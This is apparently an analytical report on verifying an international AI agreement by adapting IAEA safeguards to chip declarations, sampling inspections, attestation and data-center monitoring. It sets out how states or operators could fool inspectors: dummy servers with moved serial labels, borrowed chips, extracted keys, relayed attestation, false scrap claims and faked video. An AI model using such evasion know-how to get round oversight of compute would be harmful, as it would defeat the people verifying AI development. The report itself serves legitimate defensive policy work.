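These reports cover nuclear material itself, and the Additional Protocol extends the declaration to the industry around it. Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a state describes every building on a nuclear site and provides a map. It also reports government-backed fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the output of its uranium mines, the scale of any factory making centrifuge parts, and its plans for the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and updates are due by 15 May each year, even if nothing has changed. The state reports exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report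 the most sensitive kinds of private research, which it neither funds nor controls. Such a weak requirement would be a serious weakness in an agreement on AI, because private companies do most AI work.

The IAEA's 1972 model agreement also limits what inspectors can ask for. The agency is entitled only to the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial secrets. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study it on the state's premises instead of taking a copy away.

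### The national authority

The national authority that passes operators' records to the IAEA also checks and combines them, and is accountable for them internationally. The model agreement specifies what the national system must cover, including how operators measure material, how accurate the measurements are and how staff take a physical inventory. The IAEA must take the system's technical effectiveness into account in its own checks.

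The United States collects part of its Additional Protocol declaration through the Commerce Department. The *U.S. Additional Protocol Handbook for Sites*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, provides separate forms for buildings, manufacturing, research with government involvement and research without it. The bureau also collects declarations from American chemical companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention and administers export controls on AI chips, so it would be an obvious choice to collect data center declarations too.

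In the European Union, nuclear operators report to a regional authority, the European Commission, under the rules of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The Commission then reports to the IAEA. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2006) gives operators guidance on the technical description of a plant, the site declaration and the accounting reports. In February 2025 the Council of the EU (2025) approved a draft of new rules, partly to keep up with developments in information technology. Neighboring countries whose data centers serve one market could similarly share an authority.

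A national authority can demand records and punish companies for falsifying them, which a foreign inspector cannot do. But the authority belongs to the government that the inspectorate is checking, so while it can correct a careless company's figures, it can just as easily help a favored company leave something out.

### A declaration for a data center

The table below adapts the nuclear forms to an AI data center. Its chip and network entries follow *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would require a register of the location, type, quantity and connections of all AI chips in covered clusters, with serial numbers where available.

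| Entry | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Site and buildings | Site map and building descriptions | Building owner |
| Owners of the building and the chips | Facility identification | The owners |
| Operator | Facility operator | Operator |
| Tenants and large customers | None | Building owner and operator |
| Power capacity, including generators | Nominal capacity of a plant | Building owner and electricity supplier |
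| Floor plan | Design information | Building owner and operator |
| Chip types, quantities and serial numbers | Physical inventory listing | Chip owner |
| Network layout | Route of material through the plant | Operator |
| Planned expansion | Early design information and ten-year plans | Building owner and operator |
| Transfers | Inventory change report | Sender and receiver |
| Scrapped chips | Termination of safeguards on used-up material | Chip owner |

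Some entries are useful mainly as a check on others. Suppose an operator declares 24,000 H100s and a 40-megawatt power supply. If each chip needs about a kilowatt, including its share of the servers and cooling, the declared chips need about 24 megawatts. The remaining 16 might supply ordinary servers, a planned extension, or 16,000 undeclared chips. The floor plan and the expansion plans should show what the extra power is for, and if they don't, inspectors can ask the operator about it.

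The timing of the expansion entry matters because data centers are built quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built its first large data center in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. For a project that fast, even 180 days' notice before the chips arrived would mean reporting the project before work began. An agreement could tie the reporting duty to an event that leaves a record, such as ordering the chips or applying for a grid connection.

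Companies would probably want to protect the network layout more than any other entry, since it shows how they organize their training. Inspectors could study it on site, as they can with sensitive nuclear designs.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether to include military clusters. The nuclear model agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, provided it keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition. A similar exemption for chips would be dangerous, because a defense ministry could start a forbidden training run on the exempted chips the same day. Scher and colleagues include no such exemption, but they would let sensitive facilities rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

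### When owner, operator and user are different firms

Suppose a property company owns a data center in Norway. An American cloud company has installed its own chips there, and a French developer rents them to train a model. The property company knows the building and its power supply, and the cloud company knows the chips. Only the developer knows the full purpose of the training run and whether it has rented more chips elsewhere.

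The nuclear rule makes a state answerable for peaceful activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. In this example, all three states would have some claim to report. Norway should file the site declaration because it has legal power over the building and can send inspectors there. The cloud company should supply most of the information in it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours, network arrangements and power draw for purposes such as billing and fraud detection. The survey rates monitoring based on these records as ready to deploy now, but each company sees only its own machines, and the method does not cover firms that run chips on their own premises.

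France should report the training run, if the agreement covers runs of that size. The United States could list the foreign sites where its cloud companies have chips. Inspectors could then compare that list with Norway's declaration, much as they can compare an exporter's report with the importing state's. If both lists include serial numbers, the chips will not appear twice in the world total.

Sometimes only one party would know the full size of a cluster. Three tenants might each keep 12 H100s in the same rented hall. No tenant exceeds the draft treaty's limit alone, but the 36 chips together do, because the draft counts chips in one place as a single cluster. The landlord may be the only person who knows that all three tenants are there, so the landlord should have to report the total. If a developer instead rents a small number of chips from each of ten cloud companies, only the developer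 would know the total.

Cloud companies could address part of this by checking who their large customers are, who ultimately owns them and what they want the chips for. The survey also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and gives a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without examining the customer's data or code. This works within one cloud company. To catch a customer who uses several, the national authorities would have to pool their figures, and the customer could still avoid detection by using shell companies.

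### Ordinary companies

A nuclear authority normally knows its operators before they start, because they need a license. Data centers are ordinary commercial property, and banks, universities and retailers can all own AI chips. Depending on the threshold, an authority might have to deal with many organizations that have never heard of the agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for this problem than nuclear safeguards. Factories make inks, plastics and pesticides from some of the same chemicals that a weapons program would use to make poison gas. The convention sorts chemicals by risk and sets different production levels at which they must be declared.

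| Category | Example | Level at which a plant must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost any production |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne a year for most, 1 kg or 100 kg for the most dangerous |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |

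For a plant in the lowest category, a state declares only the plant's name, address and main activities, and which of three broad ranges its output falls into. Each state must also set up a national authority and pass laws that bind its own companies. The United States did so in 1998 with an implementing act, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for regulating AI companies.

An AI agreement could copy these tiers. Operators of the largest clusters would fill in the whole form, those with medium-sized clusters would report their chips and power supply, and those with the smallest would give only an owner, an address and a list of serial numbers. Even the shortest form should include serial numbers, because the owner of 50 small clusters can combine them into a large one, whereas a pesticide plant usually needs different equipment before it can make nerve agents.

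The European Union already collects about half of these entries for its energy policy. Under a 2023 directive and more detailed rules from 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report to a European database every year. The reports are also due by 15 May, and they give the owner, operator, location, floor area, power demand and energy use. Five hundred kilowatts would supply roughly 500 H100s, so even fairly small sites must report. But operators need not list individual chips or tenants, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

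US Executive Order 14110, on large clusters, came closer to a declaration of AI hardware, since it required companies to report each cluster's location and total computing power. It also directed the Commerce Department to draft rules on checking the identity of cloud companies' foreign customers. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters, but it had not finished the rule when the order was revoked four months later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, treats the order as proof that cloud companies can do such reporting, but the evidence is weak because the order lasted only fifteen months and its rules were only partly finished. The survey also found that the EU and the United Kingdom, like the United States, had no independent technical means of checking developers' computing figures.

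### Which nuclear tools could start soonest

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, without arguing for or against an AI agency. It groups the tools by whether their information comes from the state's own reports, the agency's fieldwork, or outside material such as news reports and information from other governments.

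Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each tool in two areas, model development and computing hardware. To judge whether each counterpart was feasible, Krawec asked how technically difficult it would be, whether one country or organization could introduce it alone or several would have to cooperate, who would be interested, willing and able to do it, and whether it could start within about a year or would take many years. The paper works through three examples.

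An open-source database received a high rating. The IAEA's version searches the internet by keyword for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, and adds new entries twice a day. Software tags each entry by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts responsible for particular countries spend five minutes to an hour a day confirming, correcting or discarding entries. A public version for AI could cover model releases, patents and shipments of computing hardware. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company, if they had the money.

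Krawec gave voluntary reporting only a medium rating because companies would have to agree to it. Some states send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, or report every month or quarter instead of once a year. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests adding known misuse, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. Companies might agree in order to avoid stricter laws. They could also form a consortium to set common standards, though Krawec considers that harder than putting public pressure on individual firms.

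The hardware inventory report, modeled on the physical inventory listing, received a low rating. Developers or data center operators would submit a confidential list of their chips, ordinary processors, motherboards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound, but no central body has the power to demand such lists.

These ratings are one researcher's judgment of what could start soon under present conditions. If they measured how much an inspector would learn, their order would be nearly reversed. A public database is limited to what companies disclose or outsiders discover, which seldom includes serial numbers, while an inspector could check an inventory report item by item on site. The inventory report's low rating reflects a lack of authority more than a lack of technology, so it would improve if governments signed an agreement and created an inspectorate.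 Krawec recommends collecting all three kinds of information so that each can corroborate the others. A public database could be running long before the first inventory report arrives.

### Deadlines in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues assume that governments have agreed to create such a body. Each state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find every covered cluster, bring it into a declared facility and submit its register. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. By the earlier calculation, 32,500 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors could not rely on the register alone to notice new chips before such a run ended.

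The treaty would control transfers much more tightly. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. Applied literally, these rules would delay routine maintenance. If 5% of the chips in a 24,000-chip data center failed each year, the operator would have to replace about 23 a week. A standing approval for repairs would avoid most of the delay.

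Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction, and owners could not sell the parts without permission. Nuclear safeguards similarly end only when the material is used up, too diluted to be useful, or practically impossible to recover.

The duty to consolidate chips goes further than nuclear safeguards, which do not require states to merge their facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger, monitored buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. Inspectors might need to be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments could buy chips from unwilling owners or offer them cheap electricity, but a university with 50 chips would still give up physical control of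 its equipment.

An appendix sets out when authorities should have found and begun monitoring clusters of each size.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Target |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | Year 2 |

This timetable conflicts with the treaty's main text. Owners are supposed to report all covered clusters by day 100, and the register is supposed to be complete by day 120, but the authorities would still be tracking down some of the smallest clusters long after that. A state acting in good faith would probably miss the second deadline, and other governments might suspect it of hiding chips. Staged legal deadlines would be more realistic. Scher and colleagues consider that option but warn that it would give states more opportunity to set up secret data centers. Their plan reduces this risk at the biggest sites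 by sending national and international staff on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

### Why the first declaration is the hardest

A state's first report has to account for everything it acquired before anybody was checking, while later reports only have to cover changes since the last one. Two nuclear cases from the early 1990s show how difficult the first report can be.

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. The results pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The composition of the plutonium also did not match the waste that should have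 come from the same process. North Korea evidently had more plutonium than it had declared, but inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites that it suspected of holding more waste. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the NPT.

Although South Africa cooperated, inspectors took about two years to assess its declaration. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and it did not admit this until 1993. Inspectors could measure the highly enriched uranium it declared, but they also had to find out whether it had once made more. They used years of operating records from the pilot enrichment plant to calculate what it could have produced, comparing the uranium-235 that went in with the amounts in the product and the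 leftover depleted uranium. There was so much depleted uranium that a small measurement error could conceal a significant amount of bomb material. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration, a finding that depended heavily on records South Africa had kept and was willing to share.

The opening inventory for AI chips would be simpler in one respect, because an agreement on future training runs requires a list of the chips that exist now, not a record of everything they have computed. An error would also matter less over time, because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, while plutonium remains usable for generations. But inspectors know of nothing in a chip that would reveal its past the way americium does in plutonium. If a state leaves 30,000 chips off its first register, inspecting the chips it did declare will not reveal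 the omission. The best evidence of the missing chips would have to come from whoever made and sold them.

### What sales records could add

International control of nuclear exports began in a similar way. Countries that exported nuclear material and equipment already knew what they had supplied. Before the IAEA had a safeguards system, these countries required buyers to declare that they would use the supplies peacefully, and some sent their own inspectors to check, according to Carlson and colleagues.

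For chips, an inspectorate could compare the sellers' records with the state's register. Suppose manufacturers' records show that 600,000 H100-equivalents went to buyers in one country. Owners have since sold 50,000 abroad and scrapped 10,000, which should leave 540,000. If the register lists 505,000, then 35,000 are missing. That is 6.5% of the expected total, but more than enough for the 90-day run in the earlier example. Some of the missing chips may be in clusters too small to declare, or in warehouses as spares. The inspectorate would need a list of serial numbers to find out which.

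Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. National authorities would see all the records, while international inspectors might check only samples. This should work well for large commercial purchases, where the seller, the buyer and often a lender keep paperwork. Scher and colleagues think it would also expose many secret government projects, since even those probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

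Sales records become less reliable as chips change hands. A manufacturer may sell to a server maker, which sells through a distributor to a customer the manufacturer doesn't know. Smugglers falsify records of the last sale. Some companies, such as Google, design their own chips and install many of them in their own data centers. Those chips have no sales records, so inspectors would need production records from the factory. A government could also order its domestic chip makers to falsify their records, so records held in another country would usually be stronger evidence.

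New chips would be easier to account for if tracking began at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide registry, a documented chain of custody for each chip and identity checks on buyers. The draft treaty would also track new chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared cluster. Neither system could recover invoices that companies had already thrown away. Even if governments never agree to share sales records, they could reduce that loss now by requiring chip makers, server companies and distributors to keep serial numbers and delivery addresses for every large sale.

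## Checking the declared chips on site

After a state submits its register, inspectors have to check that the listed chips are there. Nuclear inspectors do the same with uranium and plutonium, and the difficulty depends mostly on whether the material comes in pieces they can count. AI chips can be counted, so an AI inspectorate could borrow the simpler nuclear inspection methods.

### One equation for fuel, plutonium and chips

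At the end of each accounting period, the IAEA calculates the material unaccounted for in each material balance area:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The opening inventory, receipts and shipments come from the books, and the closing inventory comes from a physical count. At the reactor in the earlier example, 200 + 40 − 0 − 239 = 1, so one assembly is missing. Each fuel assembly is a sealed object with a serial number, so counting introduces no measurement error and the difference should be exactly zero.

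A plant that handles plutonium in bulk can't expect its records to match its measurements exactly. For example, a large reprocessing plant dissolves 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year in acid to extract the plutonium, which amounts to 8 tonnes if the fuel is about 1% plutonium. Staff estimate the amount from the volume and concentration of liquids. Some of the plutonium clings to pipes, filters and tank walls, and some leaves with the waste. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

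Suppose 80 kg is one standard deviation. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. The accounts would then have a 90% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 234 kg in a year, or 29 significant quantities. Balancing the accounts every month cuts the plutonium measured each time to 667 kg and the error to about 7 kg, which helps detect a sudden theft. It helps much less with a slow one, because an instrument that reads slightly high one month will probably read high the next.

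In 2005, 29.6 kg of plutonium, nearly four significant quantities, was unaccounted for at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. The authorities attributed the figure to normal measurement uncertainty and found no evidence of a real loss. They may well have been right, but no one could prove it from the accounts.

Chips are much more like fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them one by one and don't have to estimate how much is left as residue in pipes. Suppose a data center starts the year with 98,000 chips, receives 3,500 and ships out 1,500. The books show 100,000. If a full count finds 99,000, then 1,000 chips are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference. If the missing chips are H100s, they could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, under the earlier assumptions.

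The expected discrepancy is therefore zero. In practice, clerks will mistype serial numbers and log deliveries late. But each mistake concerns a particular chip, so an inspector can ask where that chip is, which isn't possible with 80 kg of plutonium spread over a year's measurements.

### How many chips to check

Checking 100,000 chips at five minutes each would take one inspector more than 8,000 hours. Inspectors can instead draw a random sample of serial numbers to check, much as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear items.

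Suppose M of the N chips on a list are missing. A serial number drawn at random belongs to a chip that is present with probability 1 − M/N, and n such draws all miss the gap with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. For a probability p of hitting at least one missing chip, inspectors set this expression equal to 1 − p and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors need ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 230, random checks to have a 90% chance (p = 0.9) of detecting that at least one is missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the same formula, multiplied by the number of times a year inspectors repeat the exercise. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it allows for drawing the same chip twice.

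The table applies the formula to other cases. The total of 20.2 million chips is hypothetical. Baker chose 2.5 billion as an extreme figure.

| Chips on the list | Chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 |
| 20.2 million | 32,500 | 1,430 |
| 20.2 million | 10,000 | 4,650 |
| 20.2 million | 900 | 51,700 |
| 2.5 billion | 10,000 | 580,000 |

For a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check about 2.3 × N/M chips at random, where N is the number declared and M is the number missing. The sample size therefore depends on the share of chips that are missing, not the total. Detecting that 10,000 chips are missing from 20.2 million takes about 20 times as many checks as detecting that 1,000 are missing from 100,000, although the list is 202 times as long.

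The number of chips is therefore a weaker objection to inspection than it seems. Checking a sample of 4,650 every quarter would take 18,600 checks a year, fewer than the number of seals the IAEA verifies. Baker estimates that the agency's inspectors also examine about 140,000 items a year during physical inventories. Better algorithms would add more to inspectors' work than a growing stock of chips would. By the earlier estimates, a 90-day run that needs 32,500 H100s today might need 900 in two years, so the sample would grow from 1,430 to 51,700.

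The formula works only if every chip on the list has the same chance of selection, wherever it is. Suppose a state has 100 data centers and has taken all the missing chips from one of them. If inspectors visit ten sites chosen at random, they have a 10% chance of visiting that one, however many chips they check at each. A sample of 4,650 may mean only a few dozen chips per site, but inspectors have to be able to reach all the sites, so travel would probably limit them more than checking the chips.

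Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a way to avoid some of the travel. American officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country. This method suits export controls, where the main concern is whether a chip has left the country. It is less useful for an agreement that needs to know which building a chip is in, because the owner could send the chip from a secret data center nearby and still meet the deadline.

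Even a perfect result shows only that the chips on the register are where it lists them, because the sample excludes undeclared chips.

### An inspection from start to finish

No inspectorate has visited a data center under a treaty to check its declared chips, but published work covers most of the steps. Baker adapts nuclear methods to chip accounts in an appendix to show that this is possible, but does not recommend that governments do it. Avellar and Grunewald describe visits by American export officials or private auditors.

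Before the visit, the operator sends the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany them. The inspectors then freeze the inventory by setting a time after which no chip may enter or leave. They watch the exits and examine anything that leaves the building or a room they have not yet inspected. Otherwise, staff could carry chips from one room to the next ahead of the count.

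A state could use the same trick between buildings. If it had diverted 1,000 chips, it could truck in 125 eight-chip servers from another data center and return them after the visit. Nuclear specialists call this borrowing. Inspectors can prevent it by freezing several sites at once, or by giving too little notice for the trucks to arrive in time.

An operator could also claim that a missing chip had just been shipped. Baker would therefore require data centers to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. The IAEA has a similar rule for some nuclear plants, where operators log certain deliveries and hold the material for a set time so that inspectors on random visits can check it.

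The inspectors should wait until after the freeze to draw serial numbers with their own random-number generator, because an operator who knew the numbers in advance would need just 230 genuine chips to pass the test. Staff then have a short time to find and show each selected chip, and the inspectors test whether it is genuine.

Drawing numbers from the register can reveal missing chips but not surplus ones. Inspectors therefore also have to count the chips in the server rooms and pick some from the racks to check that their numbers are on the register. An operator who wanted to hide 1,000 undeclared chips might find it easiest to put them in a hall with 100,000 declared ones, where the power supply, cooling and network are already in place.

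The rest of the building needs design information verification. Nuclear inspectors do this by looking around, taking simple length measurements and studying satellite images. Sometimes they use equipment that can detect changes to a room or hidden spaces underground. They visit during and after construction. In a data center, a corridor ten meters shorter than on the floor plan would be a reason to ask what was behind the wall.

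Inspectors can also compare the site's electricity use with the amount its declared chips should use. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult when a building mixes chips of different ages, or AI chips with other computers.

Before they leave, the inspectors renew the seals and check the cameras so the next visit can build on this count. Seals suit stored spare chips and halls that are switched off. They are awkward on a running rack, which technicians have to open for repairs, so inspectors would rely mostly on cameras there.

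A state might try to feed the inspectors false pictures, and software can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other and storing a cryptographic certificate in each camera's hardware, so that inspectors can confirm which device the pictures come from. They also suggest adapting a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners around stored items, so that a state would have to fool both at once.

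Inspectors could also monitor the doors permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at three missile assembly plants. Thirty people lived near each site and checked anything leaving that was large enough to be a banned missile. Baker notes that New START, a later treaty, dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Monitoring could be cheaper at a data center, where Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. But a chip is far smaller than a missile, so inspectors would have to search much more of what leaves.

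### Replicas and false serial numbers

A recent American criminal case shows how a serial-number check can go wrong. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. These are allegations, and *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant.

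According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the group filled a Southeast Asian company's warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. The group allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the dummies. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the group first used dummies to deceive compliance staff, then prepared some for a visit by the US Commerce Department in December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

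If the allegations are true, even crude replicas can defeat an inspection that relies on labels. The dummies did not work, so switching on a few would have exposed the fraud. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment runs, examining labels for tampering and checking the identity of everyone who attends. Cameras are also useful, since prosecutors say surveillance footage captured the sticker swap.

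A more careful cheat could put false labels on working servers with older chips. The best defense is cryptographic attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An older chip with a false label would fail this check, as would a recording of an earlier reply, which would contain the signature for a different number.

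Someone could get around attestation in two ways. They could extract the key and put it in another device. H100s already have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a well-resourced state with physical access. A server could also pass the inspector's number over the network to the genuine chip in another building and return its reply. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network during the test. They could also time a standard calculation to see whether the chip runs at its rated speed.

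The IAEA combines quick, rough measurements of many containers with careful ones on a random sample. An AI inspectorate could similarly ask every running chip for a signature, then open a few hundred servers to examine the hardware. The sampling formula assumes that checking a replica chip always exposes it. If checks exposed replicas only half the time, inspectors would need about 460 checks instead of 230 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 replicas among 100,000 chips.

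Attestation can also help between visits. Trusted servers at known locations can send messages to a chip and time its signed replies. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within about 100 km. According to Avellar and Grunewald, researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method can raise an alarm if chips leave the region, but it can't tell one building from the next, and it works only while the chips are running and connected. A cheat who controlled a trusted server could falsify the timing.

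### Failed chips and lost working time

Operators have a legitimate reason to remove a chip from the building when it breaks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 24,000 chips would replace about 108 a year, or two a week, compared with 23 a week at the 5% rate assumed earlier. But the supercomputing center replaced only about five chips a year, so the estimate is rough, and other data centers may run their chips harder or keep them longer.

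An operator could exploit this uncertainty to divert chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, a failure rate of 0.45% means 450 replacements a year, while 5% means 5,000. An operator who reported 2% when the true rate was 0.45% could remove about 1,550 working chips a year by declaring them scrap. False scrap could become the closest AI counterpart to plutonium stuck in the pipes, because both offer an innocent explanation for a shortage.

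The remedy is to track broken chips as well. Owners should record a chip sent for repair as a shipment, and its replacement as a receipt with a new serial number. For scrapped chips, Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction or cameras record it. Alternatively, owners could store the chips until they are too old to be useful. Inspectors could test a sample of chips reported as broken and compare failure rates between similar sites. These checks would leave some honest errors in the records but make it much harder to remove a thousand working chips.

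Operators will also worry about losing working time. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 23,000 chip-days to 230 checks, or about 0.06% of its yearly capacity. Four such inspections a year would take up about 0.25%. For comparison, Baker quotes the IAEA as saying that verifying the inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, and such inventories often require a shutdown.

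The average understates the disruption to long training runs, where removing a single server can stop thousands of chips working on the same task. Operators already handle hardware failures by saving their progress at intervals and restarting with a spare. Inspectors could bring their own spare chips, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for returned chips. They should not wait for the next maintenance break, because the operator could then choose when the inspection took place.

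### Why evidence of tampering is the standard

The IAEA's seals and cameras are tamper-evident. They can't stop a state from taking nuclear material, but they make it hard to do so without leaving a trace. A technician can cut a seal in seconds, but its distinctive features make it difficult to replace with a copy. The camera housings are designed to show whether anyone has opened them.

That standard reflects what inspectors can realistically achieve. A state controls the building and the guards, and it may have months to work on the equipment between inspectors' visits. Making equipment that such an opponent can never defeat would be extremely difficult, but making it hard to defeat without leaving evidence is much easier and is enough for a system whose aim is detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the same standard for AI, after considering the threats from companies,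 other private groups and states.

Tamper-proof hardware would go further than detecting tampering. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, a secure enclosure automatically punishes a break-in by destroying the chip, but a maintenance accident could also destroy expensive equipment. The table gives their feasibility ratings for some of the measures discussed here and the time each would take to design and put in place.

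| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking their identifiers | High | Less than 1 year |
| Monitoring the perimeter and exits | High | Less than 2 years |
| Identity check based on a secret key or unique physical feature | High | 1–3 years |
| Timing replies to estimate location | High | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years |

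A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably complete it in a year. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will comparable to that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Still, the ratings are a reason to start with people, lists and cameras, which need no new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

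Evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors see it in time. Because the largest sites could finish a forbidden run between quarterly visits, their seals and cameras would have to send signals to the inspectorate continuously, and inspectors would have to reach the site within days if a signal were lost.

Inspectors also need a rule for seals that break by accident. In a nuclear store, they can restore continuity of knowledge by measuring the material again, because uranium that has gone into a bomb is no longer in the store. A recount of chips is quick but less conclusive, because chips could be removed for a month, used in a forbidden training run elsewhere and returned undamaged with the same serial numbers.

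## Checking what the declared chips are used for

Counts, signed replies, seals and cameras establish where a state's chips are, but not what they were used for. A chip can spend three months on a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, whereas plutonium has to leave its sealed store to go into a bomb.

AI chips are general-purpose, and an operator can switch them between jobs with a software command. Counting the chips therefore gives inspectors only an upper limit on the computation done. That limit is enough at small sites. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours by the earlier estimate, so a site with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million H100-hours every 90 days, enough for three such runs, so inspectors have to find out how the operator used the chips.

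### How inspectors watch a centrifuge plant

The closest nuclear parallel is a plant that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators pipe many together, in series to enrich the gas further and in parallel to process more of it. A 1985 IAEA guide describes plants that enrich uranium to at most 5% for power reactors but could in principle make bomb material. The operator would rearrange the pipes to put more centrifuges in series, or feed the product through the same centrifuges repeatedly.

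Once the operator had done this, a commercial plant with a capacity of a million separative work units a year would need less than two days to produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, based on Cochran's figure of 5,000 units.

Inspectors therefore wanted to see inside the centrifuge hall, while the owners wanted to protect their designs. Six holders of centrifuge technology and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980 to settle the matter, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. They chose limited-frequency unannounced access, in which inspectors may enter the hall at short notice a limited number of times a year. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a conference paper, dates this conclusion to 4 February 1983.

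The IAEA guide gives a range of 4 to 12 visits a year, depending on how long an operator would need to rearrange the plant and then make one significant quantity. Inspectors compare the pipes with drawings and photographs, estimate the enrichment of the gas from its radiation, and may take gas samples or seal valves. In the guide's example, 12 surprise visits take only 12 of the 116 person-days that inspectors spend on the plant each year. The alternative was to keep inspectors out of the hall and monitor everything that crossed its boundary, which the guide calls complex, costly and intrusive.

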